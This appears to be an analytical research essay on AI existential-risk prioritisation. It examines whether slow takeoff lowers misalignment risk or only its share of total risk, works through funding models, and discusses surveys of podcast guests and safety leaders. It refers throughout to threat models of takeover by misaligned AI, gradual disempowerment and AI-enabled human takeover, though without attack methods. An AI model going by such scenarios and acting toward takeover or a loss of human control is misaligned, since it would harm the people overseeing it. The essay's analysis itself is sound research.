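Guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast who are optimistic about AI rarely rely on the argument that gradual development lets developers correct faults. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used three language models to extract guests' reasoning from episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. They grouped the optimists' lines of reasoning under 38 mechanisms.

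| Optimistic mechanism | Lines of reasoning |
|---|---|
| There is no credible near-term path to superintelligence | 10 |
| The danger is human misuse, because AI has no will of its own | 8 |
| Other catastrophic threats outweigh AI | 5 |
| The real danger is that AI amplifies social and economic harms | 4 |
| Developers add controls as they build AI step by step | 2 |
| Physical limits prevent a fast takeover, so society has time to respond | 2 |

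The last two are versions of the level claim, and together they account for 4 of the 101 uses of optimistic mechanisms. The three mechanisms that point to a different danger account for 17. Some of the people who used those three may still think misalignment risk is low. If AI has no will of its own, as the misuse argument assumes, then misalignment is unlikely at any takeoff speed, so most of the risk comes from elsewhere.

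The argument that other threats outweigh AI is more open to confusion. In the catalogue's summary, threats such as climate change, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens are near-certain or more credible than an AI takeover, so they should receive attention and money first. Even if this ranking is correct, it doesn't show that an AI takeover is unlikely, and a takeover could still be likely enough to need urgent work.

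In one of the study's examples, a single argument covers several dangers. The AI researcher Yann LeCun concluded that the risks of rogue superintelligence, AI-designed bioweapons and AI persuasion are all overstated, and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. He reasoned partly that everyone will have an AI assistant that blocks manipulative messages, much as a spam filter does, and that new methods spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. The assistant would defend against persuasion, and the spread of methods could prevent one company from dominating. But that spread could also help someone make a bioweapon, and neither premise shows that a superintelligent system would pursue the right goals, so each danger needs its own argument. LeCun also gives other reasons for his conclusion, including that superintelligence will emerge gradually.

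Koçak and colleagues compared LeCun with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. They traced much of the two men's disagreement to whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The two also disagreed about whether people could recover from a failure. Gradual progress helps much less if the first serious failure is fatal, and the pessimists made that point in three of their lines of reasoning.

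The study also gives a reason not to blame too much of the debate on confusion. The models classified 82% of the pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk as contradictory. In those pairs, about two-thirds of the disagreements concerned causes or forecasts, and only about 4% concerned definitions. Most of these speakers seem to expect different things to happen. But the researchers didn't assess whether the reasoning was sound, so they wouldn't have detected a speaker who gave evidence about misalignment's share of total risk and drew a conclusion about its level. Podcast guests may also argue differently from people who write about AI risk.

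### Three recurring slips

The same few missing premises would repair most of these arguments.

| Slip | Typical sentence | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| From share to level | "Most of the danger now comes from misuse, so misaligned AI is less of a threat." | Evidence that the total risk hasn't grown enough to offset misalignment's smaller share |
| From level to share | "Slow takeoff gives us time to fix misalignment, so other dangers will make up more of the risk." | Evidence that the other risks won't fall by as large a proportion |
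| From "less sudden" to "less likely" | "AI won't take over overnight, so it probably won't take over." | Evidence that people would notice a slow loss of control and be able to reverse it |

A shift from the level of misalignment risk to its share of total AI risk is easy to overlook because both claims may sound cautious. Suppose misalignment risk is 10% and other AI risks add up to 5%. If a slow takeoff cuts misalignment risk by a third while better cybersecurity and disease monitoring halve the others, misalignment's share rises from 67% to 73%, even though every risk has fallen. Anyone who expects society to use the extra time well should expect some of the other risks to fall too.

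The slip from "less sudden" to "less likely" is somewhat intuitive, since people usually have a better chance of stopping something slow. *Gradual Disempowerment* counters that economies and governments have served people's interests in the past because they needed people to work and take part. If AI can do the same work better, that need disappears, and voting and consumer choice may give people less control. Everyone might see what was happening and still find it hard to stop, because the companies that profit from replacing workers would have growing influence over the state.

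That is a reason to doubt that gradual change is safe, but it doesn't make a slow takeoff as dangerous as a fast one. If people lose control slowly, they still have the power to resist for some years, and the paper's call for research and new forms of governance depends on their being able to use those years.

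## What the confusion does to priorities

Suppose a foundation that funds alignment research becomes convinced that takeoff will be slow. If its staff conclude that a misalignment catastrophe is now less likely, they have a reason to spend less on alignment. If they conclude only that war and misuse are now more likely, alignment research may be worth about as much as before, and they have a reason to raise more money. Staff who confuse the two claims could cut alignment research even though the danger from misaligned AI has not changed.

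People setting priorities need to know the marginal value of each kind of work, which is how much one more unit of it lowers the total probability of catastrophe. Neither the level of a risk nor its share of the total measures this.

### From a probability to the value of extra work

People who compare problems for charities often split the marginal value of work on a problem into three factors. Importance is how much good solving the whole problem would do. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in work would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more unit of work increases the total work on the problem, so it is high when few people are working on it.

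For a source of AI risk, importance is roughly the level, p, since removing a 10% risk saves about ten percentage points. Let R be the amount of work already going into that source, and suppose 1% more work removes k% of the risk. One more unit of work then lowers the total by about

p × k / R

If misalignment risk is 10%, 1,000 people work on it, and 1% more work removes 0.1% of that risk, then one more person lowers total risk by a thousandth of a percentage point. If 4,000 people already work on it, one more person lowers total risk by a quarter as much.

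Dividing by R assumes that each tenfold increase in work helps about equally, as in the earlier example of a problem of unknown difficulty. Cotton-Barratt argues that this is often roughly true of such problems.

The formula doesn't include misalignment's share of the total risk. That share matters only when someone compares two sources of AI risk, because it determines the ratio between their levels.

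### Two takeoffs with the same share

In one of the hypothetical slow takeoffs described earlier, misalignment risk is 4% and the other AI risks add up to 5%. In another, they are 10% and 12.5%. Misalignment makes up 44% of the total in both. Cutting misalignment risk by a tenth lowers total risk by 0.4 percentage points in the safer world and 1.0 in the more dangerous one. Cutting the other risks by a tenth lowers it by 0.5 and 1.25.

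If equal effort cuts each source of risk by the same fraction, work on the other AI risks removes 1.25 times as much risk as work on misalignment in both worlds. The share is therefore enough to rank AI risks against each other. But a government that will pay to cut a risk by a tenth only if this removes at least 0.6 points should fund neither programme in the safer world and both in the more dangerous one. If the same money could cut the risk of a nuclear war unrelated to AI by 0.7 points, that would be the best of the three uses in the safer world and the worst in the more dangerous one.

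The table shows how this affects a budget if both kinds of work are equally tractable, extra spending removes only a small part of each risk, and funders keep paying until another million dollars would buy too little safety. Under the formula, funders should then spend on each source of risk in proportion to its level, here $10 million per percentage point. The last column shows the best way to divide a fixed total.

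| Takeoff | Misalignment risk | Other AI risks | Best spending if the total can change (misalignment / other) | Best division of a fixed $150 million (misalignment / other) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10% | 5% | $100m / $50m | $100m / $50m |
| Slow: misalignment falls | 4% | 5% | $40m / $50m | $67m / $83m |
| Slow: others grow | 10% | 12.5% | $100m / $125m | $67m / $83m |

With a fixed budget, both kinds of slow takeoff call for the same decision, so a funder who confuses them does no harm. If the budget can change, the right total is $90 million when misalignment risk has fallen and $225 million when only the other risks have grown. In the second case, alignment research should lose funding only if no new money is available. A funder who mistakes the second case for the first would cut alignment spending from $100 million to $40 million and leave spending on the other risks unchanged.

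Whether to slow AI also depends on the absolute level of risk. If a slowdown cuts every AI risk by a fifth, it lowers the total risk by 1.8 points in the safer world and 4.5 in the more dangerous one. Someone who thinks losing the benefits of faster AI is as bad as three points of risk should support the slowdown only in the more dangerous world.

Those lost benefits are hard to quantify, and measures of risk leave them out. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord compares dangers by how much each adds to total existential risk. According to EA Forum's *Total existential risk*, he acknowledges that this counts unfairly against AI, which adds to the risk but could also help humanity achieve much more. This omission matters little when choosing between alignment research and virus detection, but it matters a good deal when deciding whether to delay AI.

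### Dividing a fixed budget

Many people who choose what to work on do face something like a fixed budget, because they have one career or one grant to give. Ord's advice for them starts with how the world as a whole should divide its resources. He thinks it should divide them among risks in proportion to how much each adds to total risk, provided the risks are equally tractable or nobody knows which is more tractable. He calls this the Principle of Proportionality, and it gives the same answers as the last column of the table.

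*A critique of The Precipice*, an entry in a contest for criticising influential texts, complains that Ord gives no argument for the principle. He credits it to Cotton-Barratt in an endnote, and the article that the critique identifies as the likely source states it only as a conjecture. The principle does follow from the formula above if k is the same for every risk. The critique's other complaint is harder to answer. Ord spends much of the book estimating probabilities and hardly any estimating tractability, although some risks seem much easier to work on than others. Researchers understand the biology of pandemics fairly well, and most of the remaining obstacles are in engineering and policy, but researchers don't have a precise account of how misaligned AI would cause a catastrophe.

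Differences in tractability could easily matter more than the change in shares. In the fast takeoff, misalignment makes up 67% of the risk. If extra work on the other dangers removes twice as large a fraction of them, the best split of the money is half and half, even though misalignment's share is still 67%. When the share falls to 44%, the ratio of misalignment risk to other risk falls by a factor of 2.5. Few people could estimate the tractability of alignment to within a factor of 2.5. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* suggests that when tractability is so uncertain, a good part of the money should perhaps go to finding out what works.

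The ideal division also can't settle where the next dollar should go, because that depends on what the world already spends. Ord recommends that people and groups use their resources to bring the world's spending closer to the ideal. If the world spends $20 million of its $150 million on misalignment when the ideal is $67 million, the next dollar should go to misalignment, even if its share has just dropped by a third.

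### When something else may go wrong anyway

So far, each percentage point taken off misalignment risk has taken a point off the total. That is true if at most one catastrophe can happen. If the risks are independent instead, humanity gets through only by surviving each of them, so the chances of survival multiply. With a misalignment risk m and other risks o, the chance of avoiding both is (1 − m) × (1 − o). Removing the misalignment risk raises this to 1 − o, a gain of

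m × (1 − o)

Eliminating a 10% misalignment risk lowers the total risk of catastrophe by 9.5 percentage points when the other risk is 5%, but by only 5 points when it is 50%, because half the time the other catastrophe would have happened anyway.

So growth in other risks can make alignment work less valuable even if the risk from misaligned AI stays the same. The effect is small unless those other risks become very large. If they rise from 5% to 12.5%, misalignment's share of the total falls from 67% to 44%, a drop of a third, while the value of removing misalignment falls from 9.5 percentage points to 8.75, a drop of about 8%. Using the share to measure the value of alignment work would greatly overestimate the loss.

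High background risk also makes the value of each kind of safety work depend on the others. When m is 10% and o is 50%, removing misalignment alone saves 5 points and removing the other risk alone saves 45, but removing both saves 55. A funder who expects someone else to deal with war and misuse should therefore value alignment work more.

People find this multiplication hard. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives an example with two catastrophes that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both is then 9% × 40% = 3.6% instead of 4% × 80% = 3.2%. The paper also proves that, if money buys safety at a constant rate, it should go first to the risk with the lowest ratio of survival chance to addressability. A risk's addressability is how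 much the chance of surviving it would rise if the whole budget went to it.

Elga and colleagues then asked 2,072 people to divide an imaginary $100 million among three independent disasters to maximize the chance that none would happen. They spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the disasters that humanity was least likely to survive. Describing the disasters in terms of survival didn't help, and neither did even showing the factor by which the whole budget would multiply each chance of survival. The participants were members of the American public, so officials and professional funders might do better. Elga and colleagues recommend showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each with its effect on the overall risk, rather than a list of separate projects. The same format would help with slow takeoff, since showing a plan's effect on total risk doesn't prompt people to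 reason from shares.

Multiplying survival probabilities changes priorities little when the risks are moderate. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one danger and a 99% chance of surviving another, raising the first chance by one percentage point is worth only 10% more than raising the second by the same amount. The effect matters mainly to pessimists, who should be especially interested in whichever risk is largest.

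Independence is a strong assumption. According to *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, Ord expects most pairs of existential risks to be positively correlated, and recommends checking whether a conclusion holds under different assumptions about how the risks are related. The table shows this check for removing a 10% misalignment risk.

| How the risks are related | Points saved when other risk is 5% | Points saved when other risk is 50% |
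|---|---|---|
| They never strike in the same future | 10 | 10 |
| They are independent | 9.5 | 5 |
| They overlap as much as possible | 5 | 0 |

Risks overlap when the same weakness makes both more likely. If governments that can't cooperate would blunder into both a war and an AI takeover, preventing only the takeover may leave people to die in the war. This makes it less valuable to work on a single danger and more valuable to work on what the dangers have in common. Ord estimates that about a tenth of the existential risk over the next hundred years would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight one another. He puts the total risk at about one in six, so peace would reduce it by more than 1.5 percentage points, which is more than removing most of the individual dangers he examines would. If a slow takeoff intensifies races, slowing the race might lower both misalignment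 risk and the risk of war, but a list of each source's share of the total would not show this.

Danger that comes after takeoff matters too. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that believing in high existential risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it, across a range of models. For example, in a simple model where the risk is 50% in every century, humanity survives one more century on average, and removing this century's risk raises that to two. If the risk is 1% in every century, removing this century's risk raises the average from 99 centuries to 100. The gain is one century in both cases, even though the first removes 50 percentage points of risk and the second removes only one.

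The result reverses if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 50% this century and 0.1% in each later one, removing this century's risk gains an expected 500 centuries, whereas removing a present risk of 1% would gain only ten. So alignment research is worth most to someone who thinks aligned superintelligence would bring a long period of safety. Someone who expects slow takeoff to leave a permanent danger of war or misuse should value the research less, again without thinking misaligned AI is less likely to cause a catastrophe.

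### Working for a slow takeoff while preparing for a fast one

Cotton-Barratt and Ord drew two conclusions from their view that a slow takeoff would bring far more safety work. People should generally push for a slow takeoff, because it is safer. But they should aim present safety research at a fast takeoff, because few others will ever work on that case, so each extra contribution counts for more.

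These are compatible because they answer different questions. A researcher choosing a technical project can take the chance of a fast takeoff as given and ask where the project would help most. Someone choosing a broader strategy can't, because the strategy may change that chance. The two can also conflict. Cotton-Barratt and Ord warn that drawing attention to the power of self-improving AI, which is natural when preparing for a fast takeoff, might encourage people to build it.

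The advice to focus research on fast takeoff doesn't depend on how likely a misalignment catastrophe is in a slow one. Even if both were equally dangerous, research for a fast takeoff could be a better use of time if a slow one would allow much more work to be done later. So following the advice doesn't imply believing that slow takeoff is safe.

A commenter on the essay asked whether the answer changes if success in a fast takeoff is nearly hopeless. The chance of success might follow an S-shaped curve, where extra effort helps little at the bottom and most in the middle. The reply was that nobody understands the problem well enough to be sure of this, and that such a curve is more plausible if it plots success against the logarithm of effort.

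Which takeoff benefits more from extra safety work depends on whether that work is measured as a percentage increase or in researcher-years. Suppose safety research amounts to 100 researcher-years in a fast takeoff, with a 5% chance of success, and 10,000 in a slow one, with a 50% chance. On a standard curve relating research to success, the benefit of 1% more work is proportional to the chance of success times the chance of failure. This product is 0.0475 in the fast takeoff and 0.25 in the slow one, so 1% more work does about five times as much good in the slow takeoff. But one more researcher-year is 1% more work in the fast takeoff and only 0.01% more in the slow one, so it does about 19 times as much good in the fast takeoff. Work aimed at slow takeoff would be better only if slow takeoff were more than 19 times as likely.

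If a slow takeoff brought only ten times as much work, with the same chances of success, the 19 would fall to 1.9. The advice therefore depends on the forecast that later work will be vast.

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) examines a similar choice between preparing for AI that arrives within 20 years and for AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now. These scenarios differ in arrival date rather than takeoff speed, but here too one leaves much less time for others to help. Cotton-Barratt collected rough estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. By their median estimates, early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, present work was 1.5 times as relevant to early AI as to late AI, and total work on late AI would be ten times the total on early AI. Multiplying these ratios makes an extra unit of work on early AI about 3.3 times as valuable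 as one on late AI.

Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that present work attracts more people, so that a field 1% larger today will still be 1% larger when AI arrives. Later growth then no longer dilutes today's contribution, and the comparison depends on how much work people have already done. The median estimate was that they had done three times as much on late AI as on early AI, which makes work on early AI 0.66 times as valuable as work on late AI. He expected the truth to lie between the two models and leaned slightly towards doing more for early AI. That looks wise now that many forecasters expect very capable AI well before 2035, the end of his early period.

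The assumption about growth also applies to takeoff speed. In a slow takeoff, a technical result that people would soon have found anyway is worth little, but training someone who will later train others could be worth a lot, because there is time for the training to produce results.

A 2020 forum post argued against neglecting slow takeoff. Its writer agreed that slow takeoff was probably safer, but thought people would need competent institutions, or luck, to benefit from the extra time. People would also have to make decisions in a world AI had already changed. For example, mass unemployment might arrive well before superintelligence and cause political unrest. A law or organisation designed today might be useless by then, so the writer favoured foundational work and having people who had thought about such problems in advance.

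This is a good objection to assuming that a hundredfold increase in safety work will happen by itself, but less so to the arithmetic, which still favours fast takeoff for any technical question that many people will study later. The objection is strongest for the dangers behind the share claim, such as a government using AI to entrench itself. That government won't fund research on how to stop it, however worried the public becomes. If nobody else will do that work during a slow takeoff, doing it early could be very valuable.

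### What safety leaders wanted more of

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk work, surveyed attendees before the event. They asked whether the community should direct more or fewer resources to various risks "on the current margin", and scored the answers from −2 for "much less" to +2 for "much more". Fifty-nine people let the organisers publish their answers.

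The average was +0.78 for AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on it. The average for takeover by misaligned AI was −0.14, which looks surprising because the group's median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. As with the 2021 survey of researchers, the result does not necessarily mean that experts had stopped worrying about misalignment.

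The average of −0.14 is very small. With 59 people, the answers add up to about eight points below zero, so eight people moving from "the same" to "less" would account for it. If a typical answer differed from the average by about one point, chance alone could easily produce a result this far from zero. The preference for work on human takeover is much too large for chance to explain.

Commenters also criticised the sample. One said the organisers had mostly invited people from one intellectual circle, which he guessed represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. He added that the reading list included prominent memos about human takeover. The organisers replied that attendees' votes soon determined which memos got the most attention, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. Another commenter doubted that a meeting of this size could consist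 only of leaders, and wanted more of the strongest critics from MIRI, the movement to pause AI and academic machine learning. The figures are therefore a poor guide to what the whole field thinks, but these criticisms don't affect what the respondents meant by their answers.

The wording of the question affects how the answers can be interpreted. Some respondents may have answered "more" to everything because they wanted every kind of work to grow. Others may have imagined dividing a fixed total, so that more work on one risk meant less on another. For them, a negative score for misalignment might only reflect wanting more work on human takeover.

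Even people who understood the question the same way could have given the same answer for different reasons. The table shows three invented respondents who each think an extra unit of work on human takeover is worth twice as much as an extra unit on misalignment, assuming equal tractability.

| Respondent | Misalignment risk | Human takeover risk | Present division of work (misalignment / human takeover) |
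|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks misalignment is unlikely | 2% | 4% | 50 / 50 |
| Thinks human takeover is very likely | 10% | 20% | 50 / 50 |
| Thinks misalignment gets most of the attention | 10% | 5% | 80 / 20 |

All three would move resources away from misalignment, but only the one who puts misalignment risk at 2% thinks it is low. The one who worries about the division of work considers misalignment twice as likely as human takeover. A respondent might also think misalignment is likely and neglected, but that more money wouldn't help.

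The published data can't rule out any of these explanations, because the organisers asked for one probability covering all causes and didn't ask how likely misalignment was. Comments from respondents and attendees give some support to neglectedness. One respondent thought all the issues deserved much more support and had based the answers mainly on "which ones seem most neglected". The organisers' summary of attendees' memos reports broad agreement that risks from aligned AI could be as important as alignment and deserved much more attention. People who think two dangers are about equally important, but that one gets far less attention, will want to move resources towards the neglected one without believing that the other has shrunk.

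Respondents who expected AI that could do over 90% of jobs by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned takeover, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less. Part of the reason may be that people who expected such AI sooner also tended to give higher estimates of existential risk. But the correlation was weak, at −0.25, so expected dates account for only about 6% of the variation in those estimates. Another possible explanation is Cotton-Barratt's argument that if AI arrives late, many other people will have time to work on alignment, so an extra researcher today adds less, however dangerous misaligned AI turns out to be.
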